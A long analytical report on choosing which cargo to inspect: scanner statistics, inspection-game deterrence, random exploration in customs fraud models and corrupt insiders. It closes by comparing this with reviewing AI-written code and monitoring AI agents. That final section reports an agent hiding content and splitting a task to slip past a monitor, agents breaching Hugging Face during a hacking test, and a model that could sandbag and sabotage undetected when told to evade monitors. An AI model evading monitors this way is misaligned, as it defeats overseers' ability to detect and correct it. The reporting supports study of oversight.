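In fiscal 2024, the scanners in front of the booths led officers to refer almost 28,000 passenger vehicles and more than 15,000 commercial vehicles for further inspection. Between May 2024 and May 2025, they contributed to 82 seizures, 48 from passenger vehicles and 34 from commercial ones. These figures suggest about one seizure for every 500 referrals, although the periods do not match exactly.

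That is a poor hit rate, but some of the seizures were large. The truck scanners helped officers find more than 9,400 kilograms of drugs in those 34 cases, an average of about 280 kilograms per case. Whether the seizures justified 15,000 inspections depends on how long each inspection took, which GAO does not report.

Scans of vehicles that officers picked look far more productive. CBP says that scanning about 2 percent of passenger vehicles this way accounted for more than 90 percent of its drug seizures in fiscal 2017 to 2021. This supports targeting less strongly than it seems to, because CBP was scanning hardly any other vehicles at the time and so had little chance of finding drugs in them. A fairer test would compare seizures per thousand scans among vehicles that officers picked and vehicles that drove through unselected, using the same type of scanner for both.

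### Can a computer read the images?

If CBP scanned every vehicle that entered by land and an officer spent one minute on each image, reviewing the images would take about 1.9 million hours a year, or more than 1,000 full-time staff. CBP hopes software can do part of this work by marking unusual shapes or clearing ordinary images without human review.

CBP awarded three contracts for such algorithms in 2023 and a fourth for an independent review of the systems and their design. Diane Sabatino, the CBP official who gave the scanning rates in January 2026, told the same hearing that AI was already helping to automate image analysis, but that a number of the algorithms on the border with Mexico were still "in training". Her prepared testimony said that CBP had set aside more than $1 billion from a 2025 law for scanners, AI and other support. In June 2026 MeriTalk reported that CBP had asked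 companies for information about using AI with its scanners.

Older equipment makes the software harder to train. An algorithm can learn from past scans only if someone has recorded what each vehicle contained. GAO found that CBP's stand-alone scanners use different software for each manufacturer and cannot attach an officer's decision to the image. CBP has been pursuing a single viewer for all of them since at least 2017, and closed its first request for bids on a commercial product in January 2025.

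No publicly available independent test measures how often these algorithms miss contraband or flag harmless vehicles. Such a test would need scans of vehicles with known contents, and officers would have to read the same images for comparison. CBP would also need to keep checking a random sample of the vehicles the software cleared, to learn what it missed.

Air cargo scanners can be hard to test convincingly. TSA already approves scanners that build a three-dimensional X-ray image of a parcel and use a computer to look for explosives. FreightWaves reported that TSA tried a new version on up to 4,000 parcels a day at the UPS hub in Louisville, Kentucky. TSA could not put live explosives on the conveyor belt, so it measured image quality with a kit from the manufacturer. GAO objected that TSA had not independently shown the kit was a valid substitute. TSA replied that a Department of Homeland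 Security laboratory had certified the kit's performance, but officials at the laboratory said it does not certify test kits.

### Scanning by country of origin in Europe

Antwerp and Rotterdam are the main ports through which cocaine enters Europe, much of it hidden among fruit and other goods from Latin America. Belgium plans to scan every container that reaches Antwerp from the countries it considers the highest risk. Containers from other countries would still go through ordinary targeting. Dutch customs also concentrates on Latin American cargo at Rotterdam.

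Scanning every container from selected countries could work well if most drug loads come from those countries. Suppose a port receives a million containers, 100 of which hold cocaine, and that 50,000 containers come from the selected countries, including 80 with cocaine. Scanning all 50,000 would cover 80 percent of the cocaine loads with 5 percent of the scans that full coverage would need. If only 20 of the loads came from those countries, the same number of scans would cover 20 percent. Under this rule, smugglers also cannot avoid the scan by filling in the forms more carefully, and a corrupt officer has less freedom to let a particular container through.

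The results so far are hard to judge. Belgian customs reported that cocaine seizures at Antwerp fell from about 116 tonnes in 2023 to about 44 tonnes in 2024. Less cocaine may have passed through the port, or smugglers may have hidden it better. The totals also combine seizures from containers scanned because of their origin with seizures from containers chosen for other reasons, so they are weak evidence of the policy's effect.

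### How the cases compare

The costs in the table are rough. The figure for truck scanners assumes that each machine lasts ten years. CBP estimated that it needed 65 scanners for all 13 million commercial vehicles a year, so each would scan about 200,000. A scanner that costs $8.5 million to $14 million to buy and install would cost $4 to $7 per truck, excluding staff and maintenance.

| Case | Cost per check | Alarms or referrals | Who does the work | Where |
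|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation portals | $6 in Merrick and McLay's model | 2.5% in the same model | A machine, then an officer if it sounds | US port exits |
| Cargo on passenger flights | About 5 cents a pound | Not published | Shippers, freight forwarders and airlines | Factories, warehouses and airports |
| Cars from Mexico | Not published | About 0.5% of scans | CBP officers reading images | Mostly before the inspection booth |
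| Trucks | $4 to $7 for equipment | Not published | CBP officers reading images | Mostly before the inspection booth |
| Rail containers | Not published | Not published | CBP officers reading images | On the track at the border |
| Selected containers at Antwerp | Not published | Not published | Belgian customs | On arrival in Europe |

CBP has covered almost all of its seaport traffic with radiation portals but little more than a third of its trucks with scanners, even though the scanners cost about as much per vehicle as the portals do per container. The portals fitted into existing exits and needed an officer only when an alarm sounded, whereas the truck scanners needed construction at crowded crossings and someone to look at every image.

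Air cargo screening is the closest parallel to the container mandate, because the same law required both and checking everything at the last stop would have caused long queues. TSA avoided the queues by having companies check goods as they packed them. CBP could in principle ask foreign factories to do the same before they seal a container, and its trusted-trader programme already sets security standards for some of them. But CBP needs a foreign government's cooperation to inspect those factories, while TSA can inspect a US warehouse at any time. A factory's own search would also offer little protection if the smugglers worked there.

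## How should inspections be chosen when smugglers adapt?

Customs can use risk scores to choose most inspections, but it should also give every container some chance of a random one. A chance far below 100 percent can deter smugglers who have a lot to lose, though probably not terrorists. Random inspections also give the agency data on shipments its model would otherwise pass over. In a simulation with five years of data from one African country, a model that chose a tenth of its inspections at random found about three times as much revenue as one that always chose the highest scores. Both benefits depend on keeping corrupt staff from controlling the selection.

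### Why a good score may not last

A score's accuracy is measured on past shipments. People who face the same rule often enough can learn what it responds to and change their behaviour, so an unchanged score can become less accurate.

Honest trade also changes. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) describe a country where the main source of one group of goods changed within a few years, an example of what they call concept drift. Some of them had developed DATE, the fraud model that Nigeria tried out in 2020, and they report learning from a live pilot that drift could ruin the model's performance.

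An agency can respond by updating the score, but only after it has found examples of the new pattern. It can also choose some inspections at random, so that even a smuggler who knows how the draw works can't tell whether it will include a particular container.

### How much inspection deters a smuggler?

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. A smuggler decides whether to send a load, and the agency decides how often to inspect. The smuggler gains *g* if nobody inspects the container and loses *L* if an inspector finds the load. If the agency inspects with probability *p* and never misses anything, the smuggler can expect to make:

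(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

This is negative, so smuggling doesn't pay, when:

*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

Suppose a successful load earns $100,000 and a failed one costs $900,000, counting the goods, fines and time in prison. The threshold is a failure rate of 10 percent. At that rate, a smuggler who sends ten loads can expect to earn a total of $900,000 on nine of them and lose $900,000 on the other. Any higher rate makes the business unprofitable.

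If inspections find only half of the loads, the agency has to inspect twice as often. The table keeps the gain at $100,000.

| Loss if caught | Rate needed if inspections find every load | Rate needed if they find half |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | 100% |
| $900,000 | 10% | 20% |
| $1.9 million | 5% | 10% |
| $9.9 million | 1% | 2% |

CBP images about 5 percent of sea containers. If it chose them at random and found all the contraband in them, it would deter only smugglers who stood to lose at least 19 times what they could gain. Someone who risks only the cargo probably doesn't stand to lose that much. Doubling the loss roughly halves the inspection rate needed to deter a smuggler, so prosecuting more of the people behind the loads can deter as much smuggling as buying more scanners.

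The threshold applies to each kind of shipment separately. If customs inspects 20 percent of containers from unfamiliar importers and 1 percent from trusted ones, a smuggler with access to a trusted company faces only a 1 percent chance of inspection. The terrorists in Wein's model of nuclear smuggling switched to trusted traders for the same reason. Deterrence therefore requires a minimum inspection rate for everyone. A 10 percent minimum would mean 1.2 million inspections a year, about twice the number of containers CBP imaged in fiscal 2011.

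Deterrence is also hard to sustain, because when it works, inspectors find little. Suppose an inspection costs $600 and the agency values each find at $60,000. Inspections pay for themselves only while at least one in 100 inspected containers holds smuggled goods. An agency that judges inspections by their finds will cut them as smuggling declines, until smuggling becomes profitable again.

A public commitment to a fixed rate can prevent this. *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect* (2011) models how much inspection would deter attackers from shipping weapons, and assumes that the agency announces in advance how many containers it will inspect. Announcing the rate does no harm as long as the agency keeps secret which containers it will inspect.

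### Attackers with little to lose

The formula gives a very different threshold for someone who cares little or nothing about being caught. If *L* is zero, the threshold is 100 percent, and if an attacker values success ten times as much as he fears failure, it is 91 percent. Scanning every container with equipment that recognises 80 percent of weapons would not deter either attacker, although it would still stop most of their attempts.

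Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011), in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, applied this kind of reasoning to terrorists. They used publicly available data to quantify a game-theory model in which the defender can inspect containers and also retaliate. They found that partial inspection may be enough if the defender can credibly threaten severe retaliation. Without such a threat, partial inspection could work in theory but perhaps not in practice, and deterrence is likely to require inspecting every container.

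These results held when Haphuriwat and colleagues varied the model's parameters. They concluded that the government's position on retaliation matters at least as much as the percentage of containers it inspects.

Deterrence then depends on whether terrorists believe the threat of retaliation. Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, objected that a government may announce retaliation and then not want to carry it out. In their version of the game, the defender decides whether to retaliate in a third stage, after the attempt has succeeded or failed. Retaliation has drawbacks as well as rewards for the defender, so the attacker may rightly dismiss the threat, in which case partial inspection fails to deter.

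The threat of retaliation is presumably more credible against a state that supplies a weapon than against a group with no territory, because the defender knows where to find the state. But the defender would first have to work out who was responsible. Partial inspection is therefore a much more promising way to deter drug smugglers than nuclear terrorists.

### The square-root rule

Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, studied how often airport screeners should check passengers who pose different risks. Some people had proposed selecting passengers by ethnicity or nationality. Press showed that checking passengers in proportion to their estimated risk is no better than choosing them at random, even if the estimates are perfectly accurate.

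The argument assumes one offender in a large population and checkpoints that keep no record of whom they have already checked. Person *i* is the offender with probability *pᵢ*, and each check picks person *i* with probability *qᵢ*. If that person is the offender, it takes 1/*qᵢ* checks on average to find them. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives:

average number of checks = Σ *pᵢ* / *qᵢ*

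With *N* people, random selection sets every *qᵢ* to 1/*N*, and the average is *N* checks. Checking in proportion to risk sets *qᵢ* equal to *pᵢ*, so every term in the sum is 1 and the average is again *N*. The average is lowest when *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*. Under this rule, someone 100 times as risky as another person gets ten times as many checks.

As an example, take 10,000 people, 100 of whom are each 100 times as likely as any of the others to be the offender.

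| How officers choose | Checks spent on the 100 risky people | Average checks to find the offender |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 10,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 10,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 9% | 5,970 |
| Each person once, riskiest first | The first 100 checks | 2,540 |

Proportional checking finds the offender quickly if he is one of the 100. But it uses half its checks to search those 100 people repeatedly, though nearly all of them are innocent. If the offender is someone else, the search takes about twice as long as a random one. The square-root rule is a compromise that wastes fewer checks on repeats.

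The method in the last row avoids repeats, and it is closer to what customs can do. A shipment arrives once, and CBP records whether officers examined it, so CBP mostly doesn't have the problem of repeats that the square-root rule solves. If the risk estimates are accurate, CBP can start with the riskiest shipment and work down the list.

The comparison with Press's checkpoint fits companies better than containers. An importer who ships every week resembles a frequent flyer, and officers who have searched 50 of its containers without finding anything may be wasting their time on the next one. The comparison is still loose, because Press's offender is guilty every time he passes a checkpoint, while an importer may send 50 legal containers and then one with drugs. CBP can also lower an importer's score after clean inspections, which is impossible at a checkpoint that keeps no records.

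The offender in Press's model doesn't react to the checks, either. Press's rule spreads inspections more widely than proportional checking, which is useful against smugglers who adapt, but his proof doesn't cover them. An agency that wants to deter them needs the minimum rate from the inspection game.

Press also extended the result to checks that can fail because an officer looks at the offender without recognising him, which makes it more relevant to cargo. If a look succeeds with probability *sᵢ*, the best rate is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*/*sᵢ*. If two groups are equally risky but a look is a quarter as likely to succeed in one of them, that group should get twice as many looks. Press admits that this may seem counterintuitive, since officers search more where they are less likely to recognise an offender.

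For a port, that would mean paying more attention to dense cargo that X-rays penetrate poorly. But the formula assumes that each look has an independent chance of detection. A second X-ray of the same dense load will probably fail for the same reason as the first, so opening the container would be better.

### What the model never learns

A customs service that always inspects the containers with the highest risk scores is using what it already knows, which computer scientists call exploitation. Inspecting containers to learn about them is called exploration, and it takes officers away from exploitation.

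Suppose officers can inspect 1,000 declarations a week, and the model estimates that 5 percent of furniture declarations and 1 percent of machinery declarations are fraudulent. The true figure for machinery is 10 percent. If officers follow the model, they inspect only furniture and find about 50 frauds a week. This confirms the estimate for furniture, but the officers learn nothing about machinery, so the error can last for years.

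If inspectors use 100 inspections on machinery, they will expect to find one fraud but will probably find about ten. They can then move the rest of their inspections to machinery and find about 100 frauds a week. If the model had been right about machinery, they would have found about four fewer frauds a week by making those 100 inspections, far fewer than they could miss by never checking machinery.

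*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) analyses the same problem for insurance claims. It shows that if an insurer always investigates the claims most likely to be fraudulent, its model may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it investigates. Choosing claims at random avoids this but finds less fraud. The paper proposes selecting claims at random while giving those more likely to be fraudulent a higher chance of selection.

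*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which the results of selected cases are enough to evaluate an algorithm precisely, despite the selective labels problem. Every kind of case must have a real chance of being selected, and selection must not depend on anything relevant that is missing from the data. Random selection meets both conditions, but customs officers break the second whenever they act on something they noticed but didn't record.

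### Five years of simulated inspections

Kim and colleagues tested exploration on import declarations from three African countries, which they call M, N and T to protect the data. Officers in all three had inspected nearly everything, so the researchers knew which declarations were fraudulent. They could hide most of the inspection results from a model and reveal only those for the declarations it selected.

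The model began with one month of data. Each week it ranked the new declarations and was then retrained on the results of the inspections it had selected. The share of declarations that could be inspected fell by ten percentage points a week, from 100 percent to 10 percent, and then stayed there. The full period was four years in country M and five in the others. One version used DATE to choose every inspection, while another used it for 90 percent of them and chose the rest at random.

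The last two columns show the extra tax each version found, as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections. The figures are 13-week averages.

| Country | Declarations | Fraudulent | Highest scores only | With 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 420,000 | 1.6% | 60% | 62% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83% | 84% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 16% | 57% |

The random inspections made almost no difference in countries M and N, but in country T, DATE had nearly stopped working without them. Alone, it found 16 percent of the possible revenue there, not much more than the 11 percent or so found by inspecting 10 percent of declarations at random.

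Each version inspected 410,949 declarations in country T. The version that used only high scores repeatedly selected a small group of 1,392 importers. It chose about 255,000 declarations that the mixed version did not, and only 5.9 percent of these were fraudulent. The country's average was 8.2 percent, so choosing the same number of declarations at random would have caught more fraud.

The mixed version's random inspections reached more than 8,700 importers, and the results changed which declarations DATE later selected. DATE then gave high scores to about 217,000 declarations that the other version never inspected, and 36.4 percent of those were fraudulent.

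By the published rates, the 41,100 random inspections found only about 2,400 frauds, while about 30 percent of DATE's own choices were fraudulent. If DATE had chosen those 41,100 as well, with the same success, it would have found about 10,000 more frauds, which is a generous estimate of how many were missed by inspecting at random. Overall, the mixed version found about 114,000 frauds and the other version about 48,000.

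For example, one importer had declared 59 shipments since January 2015, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated officers had inspected none. In August 2017 an exploratory inspection found $71 of unpaid tax. DATE then began to flag the importer's declarations and caught further frauds, including one worth $2,387. Kim and colleagues counted 1,652 importers with a similar pattern. The version without exploration inspected only 74 of them.

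Kim and colleagues also tried more sophisticated ways to explore, including bATE, which selects declarations that have uncertain predictions, differ from one another and could bring in a lot of tax. When bATE chose every inspection, it found far more revenue than random selection did. When it chose only a tenth of inspections in a mixed strategy, it was only slightly better, collecting 57.6 percent of possible revenue in country T compared with 56.7 percent for random selection. They advise customs services to start with a simple method.

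Another of their methods, gATE, switches to random selection whenever the model performs badly on recent data. It does this because poor results may mean importers have worked out how the model behaves, and random choices are harder to exploit.

### How much exploration is enough?

Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, added a fourth country, C, and compared 11 mixtures, ranging from no random inspections to only random inspections. They used XGBoost instead of DATE. The best mixture differed by country. The last two columns show how many frauds officers found in the final six months, as a share of the most they could have found.

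| Country | Share of declarations inspected | Best share of inspections to make at random | Frauds found with no random inspections | Frauds found with the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2% | None | 96% | 96% |
| N | 10% | None | 87% | 87% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| T | 10% | 10% | 10% | 45% |

In Country C, exploration performed worse at first. Inspecting only high-scoring shipments worked best until 2018, when trade patterns changed and the mixture with 20 percent random inspections took the lead. A customs director judged on the first two years would have had good reason to drop the mixture. Over the whole period, it found slightly fewer frauds, 26.6 percent of the maximum compared with 27.8, but brought in slightly more revenue, 27.8 percent compared with 26.1.

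Kim and colleagues found a small benefit from exploration in countries M and N, while Mai and colleagues found that it only made results worse. The different models and the lower inspection rate that Mai and colleagues used in country M may explain this. For country T, Kim and colleagues found that 30 percent exploration worked best after 120 weeks, while Mai and colleagues preferred 10 percent. Both studies found that country T needed some exploration, but neither gives a figure that another customs service could safely copy.

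Customs can't know the best share of random inspections in advance, so Mai and colleagues designed a method, ADAPT, that adjusts it as data arrive. ADAPT first measures how much new declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 limits the random share to between 5 and 55 percent. Within that range, ADAPT favours the shares that have recently led to more finds.

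In country T, ADAPT found almost as many frauds over the whole period as the best fixed mixture. In country C, it found slightly more than either the best mixture or high scores alone. It did worse than high scores alone in the two countries that needed no exploration, by about three percentage points in country N and seven in country M, because it used some inspections to guard against a change that didn't happen.

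ADAPT was especially useful for importers new to the model. In country T, it secured 13.2 percent of the revenue available from their declarations, compared with 1.1 percent from choosing inspections by high scores alone.

ADAPT detects changes in what importers declare. If smugglers change what is inside the containers but not the paperwork, the drift measure will stay the same, although a fall in finds might still lead ADAPT to adjust.

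Both studies also replay old declarations, so the importers in them could not respond to the model. They show that exploration helps when trade changes, but not how it performs against people trying to beat it. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, a study of card fraud, came closer by simulating fraudsters who changed their behaviour to avoid detection. Its method also mixed exploration with exploitation, and it earned more in total than commonly used models that don't keep learning, though real criminals may behave differently.

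Exploration works much more slowly for rare contraband. If one container in 1,000 held drugs, the number of random inspections done in country T would find about 41 loads, too few for a model to learn much from. Random inspections can still help deter drug smugglers, because deterrence doesn't require the model to learn anything.

### Selection and corrupt insiders

A random draw works only if nobody can interfere with it. Many customs services assign declarations to inspectors at random so that importers can't choose a friendly inspector. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) tested whether assignments were random at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. Customs collects nearly half of the country's tax revenue, and most of that comes through Toamasina, where about 16 inspectors work.

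They looked for pairs of inspectors and customs brokers (the agents who handle importers' paperwork) who dealt with each other more often than chance would explain. A typical broker filed 173 declarations in six months. If 16 inspectors shared these equally, each would get about 11, though chance might give one inspector 5 or 17. If one inspector got 40, someone had almost certainly arranged it.

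Chalendard and colleagues found that inspectors broke the rule of random assignment to handle 10 percent of declarations. These declarations showed more signs of tax evasion than others, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and less often called them fraudulent. Without the manipulation, the average tax on these declarations would have been 26 percent higher, and the port's total tax revenue 3 percent higher. In any six-month period, two inspectors accounted for 55 percent of the losses.

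The researchers inferred, without seeing any bribes, that brokers were paying computer staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted, and sharing the unpaid tax with that inspector. Other evidence supports this, including a survey in which only 23 percent of inspectors said their colleagues acted with integrity.

Managers who relied on the usual performance figures would have missed the corruption. The most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than honest ones because they had arranged to handle the most valuable shipments, so a manager who ranked inspectors by revenue would have rewarded them.

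Madagascar's customs service punished some inspectors, suspended the head of its computer department and put an outside organisation in charge of the random assignment. This almost eliminated the suspicious pairings. Within a few months, however, customs staff had begun to withhold 7.2 percent of declarations from the outside organisation. The suspicious pairings returned, but only among the withheld declarations.

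The outside organisation's draw was still random, but it no longer covered every declaration. The researchers found this by comparing the full list of declarations with the list the organisation had received. Any customs service that inspects at random could do the same check, and could also test whether some brokers appear in the sample less often than their share of trade would predict.

The manipulation in Madagascar affected who inspected a declaration, not whether it was inspected. But an insider who can change the inspector can probably also change whether an inspection happens. Risk scoring offers more ways to do this than random selection, because staff can alter the data, the rules or the record of a waiver. In 2004, GAO asked CBP for random inspections that ports could not waive, which would remove at least one of these ways.

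In a randomised trial in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that giving customs better information helped curb fraud, but that corruption appeared to weaken the effect. An inspector who has agreed to let a shipment through will do so regardless of its risk score, so customs also needs someone else to re-examine a random sample of the shipments its inspectors have cleared.

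## What does the cargo record tell us about reviewing AI-produced work?

Some software companies now check AI-written code much as ports check cargo, with machines looking at most or all of it and people looking closely at a part. The customs figures suggest that a risk score is a good way to choose that part only if the score is far more accurate than the one CBP measured in 2012. AI-produced work is in some ways easier to check than cargo, because a machine can read all of it and people can undo many of the mistakes. But a model that reviews the work may miss the same faults as the model that produced it.

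### How much of the work people still read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for review before adding them to the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

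The number of code changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company filled most of the gap with software that reviews code.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
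| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 after. People reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the 310, so they were reviewing more than twice as many changes. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

An approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong or just clicked a button. Some of CBP's examinations are ambiguous in the same way.

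Quality did not obviously fall when human review did. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before. They merged 85 percent of changes into the shared code, down from 91 percent, a difference He and colleagues call essentially flat. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

These are weak tests, because the merge rate is poor evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and reverts miss faults that nobody has noticed. The number of reverts per developer also rose by an estimated 1.4 times, even though reverts were a smaller share of the total. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

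The company gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, so most firms have probably not gone as far, but AI developers have. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

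### A risk score for code changes

The closest counterpart to ATS is a score that Meta, the owner of Facebook, gives each code change to estimate how likely the change is to cause a severe fault that affects users. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the score worked at the time.

| | ATS | Meta's score |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Importer, shipper and their records | The author's past changes, and whether the author created the file |
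| Past trouble | Earlier violations | Earlier severe faults in the same file or folder |
| What is inside | Goods declared on the manifest | Lines and files changed, programming language, complexity |
| Who sets the weights | CBP staff | A statistical model fitted to past faults |
| What a high score does | Officers hold and examine the shipment | Meta blocks the change during sensitive periods |

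Meta's production model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs as ATS does and turns the sum *s* into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

Meta blocks the riskiest 5 percent of changes on weekends, when few engineers are around to repair faults, and the riskiest 50 percent at the busiest times, such as Black Friday. Whoever wrote a blocked change can wait, rework it to lower its risk score, or ask a manager for an exception.

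Abreu and colleagues tested the regression and several language models on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023. Of these, 305 (0.17 percent) had caused severe faults.

| Share of changes blocked | Faults caught at random | Faults caught by the regression | Faults caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

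The regression used only facts about the change, while the language model read the code itself. Even so, before Meta's engineers fine-tuned it on past faults, the language model caught only 22.6 percent of faults at the 10 percent level, fewer than the regression did.

Most of the changes that even the best model would have blocked were harmless. At the 10 percent level, it would have stopped about 18,100 changes to catch 129 faults, or about one fault for every 140 changes stopped. Its odds ratio was still about 6.6, compared with 1.8 for the customs score.

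Meta's figures are also more trustworthy than CBP's because they don't depend on which changes someone chose to inspect. Every change in the test had gone live, and experts had traced each severe fault to the change that caused it.

The usefulness of such a score depends heavily on how common faults are. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) found that about 5 percent of code changes at Amazon's Prime Video led to incidents that engineers had to formally investigate. That is about 30 times the rate in Meta's test, although the two companies may define incidents differently. If a score were as accurate at Prime Video as Meta's best model was in that test, more than one in six of the changes it flagged would lead to an incident.

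### When a low score replaces the reviewer

Meta at first used the score to stop risky changes, and now also uses it to let safe ones through without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) that developers were submitting 51 percent more changes each month than a year earlier, and that each change contained about twice as much code. The share that people reviewed within a day was falling.

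The new system, RADAR, first checks who or what wrote a change. Some tools make the same fixed edit in thousands of places without using AI. Meta can approve such a tool once and then accept everything it produces. Each AI-written change has to pass three checks:

- It must not touch code that Meta reserves for human reviewers.
- Its risk score must be low enough. The usual limit is the safest 20 percent of changes, or the safest 50 percent for AI tasks with a good record.
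- An AI reviewer must read the code, classify every part of it as safe, and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Many AI tasks also need 60 days without an incident to qualify for automatic approval, and they must stay within a daily limit. A change that passes waits a set time before it goes in, so a person can still reject it. Human-written changes face a stricter default limit, the safest 5 percent, presumably because they vary more than the repetitive jobs Meta gives to AI.

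RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

Those ratios are less impressive than they sound, because RADAR is supposed to select changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. In the 2024 test, the riskier half of changes contained 85 to 88 percent of the severe faults. The safer half had only between a fifth and an eighth as many, with no change in how anyone reviewed it. RADAR's other filters may account for the rest of the gap, but the comparison can't show whether human reviewers would have prevented more incidents. Meta could find out by having people also review a random sample of the changes RADAR approves.

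The paper's claim that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" is harder to interpret, because a time can't fall by more than 100%. It probably means that changes took several times as long with human review.

Other companies have moved in the same direction. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company that handles tens of thousands of code changes a day. It used to ban all changes during the holiday season and now restricts them according to risk.

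### An alarm on every session

OpenAI monitors its AI agents much as radiation portals check containers, with people stepping in only after an alarm. An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a web browser or command line, to carry out a task. A second model reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, and alerts staff to anything suspicious.

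AI News reported that by March 2026 the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of the company's internal coding sessions in about five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system, and none set off an alert at the highest level. IT Brief Australia reported that less than 0.1 percent of this traffic went unmonitored.

If there were 30 million sessions, reviewers had to look at about one in 30,000. At the 2.5 percent alarm rate that Merrick and McLay assumed for radiation portals, reviewers would have had 750,000 alerts to resolve. The monitor's much lower alarm rate keeps the work manageable, but it doesn't show how much the monitor misses.

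In one case, an agent tried to hide suspicious content and split a task into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. A monitor that judged each step separately could easily have missed this. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and changing them made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

A more serious gap was that the monitoring covered mainly internal coding work, and much less of the research in which OpenAI trained and tested new models. In July 2026, agents in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, set the goal of monitoring all work in which a model is connected to tools. OpenAI said its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

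That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim about an incident it had already studied in detail. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alarm on June 27, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Under OpenAI's new rules, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, much as CBP officers must hold a high-risk shipment.

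A model can leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, just as shielding can hide a radioactive source from a portal. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. The model's technical documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, described this as "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

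OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra behaves better or that its misbehaviour is harder to see. The monitors also examine how an agent uses its tools, so they don't depend entirely on what it writes about its plans.

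### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them defective, and reviewers catch every defect in the outputs they review. The table compares ways of choosing which outputs to review. The second row uses CBP's 2012 rates, and the fourth uses the rates of Meta's best 2024 model at the 10 percent level. The fifth row uses invented rates of 60 percent for defective outputs and 4 percent for sound ones.

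| How reviewers choose | Outputs reviewed | Defects found | Reviews per defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | about 4 | 100 |
| Score with the customs rates | 363 | 6 | 58 |
| At random | 456 | about 5 | 100 |
| Score with Meta's rates | 1,027 | 42 | 24 |
| Strong score | 456 | 60 | 8 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

With the customs rates, the score finds only two or three more defects than random choice. The strong score finds 60 defects with less than 5 percent of the work of reviewing everything. No model in Meta's test did nearly as well. The best one caught 26 percent of the faults when it flagged 5 percent of changes. Adams and colleagues mention catching 60 percent of incidents by flagging 10 percent of changes, but they give this as an example of the score's purpose, not as a result.

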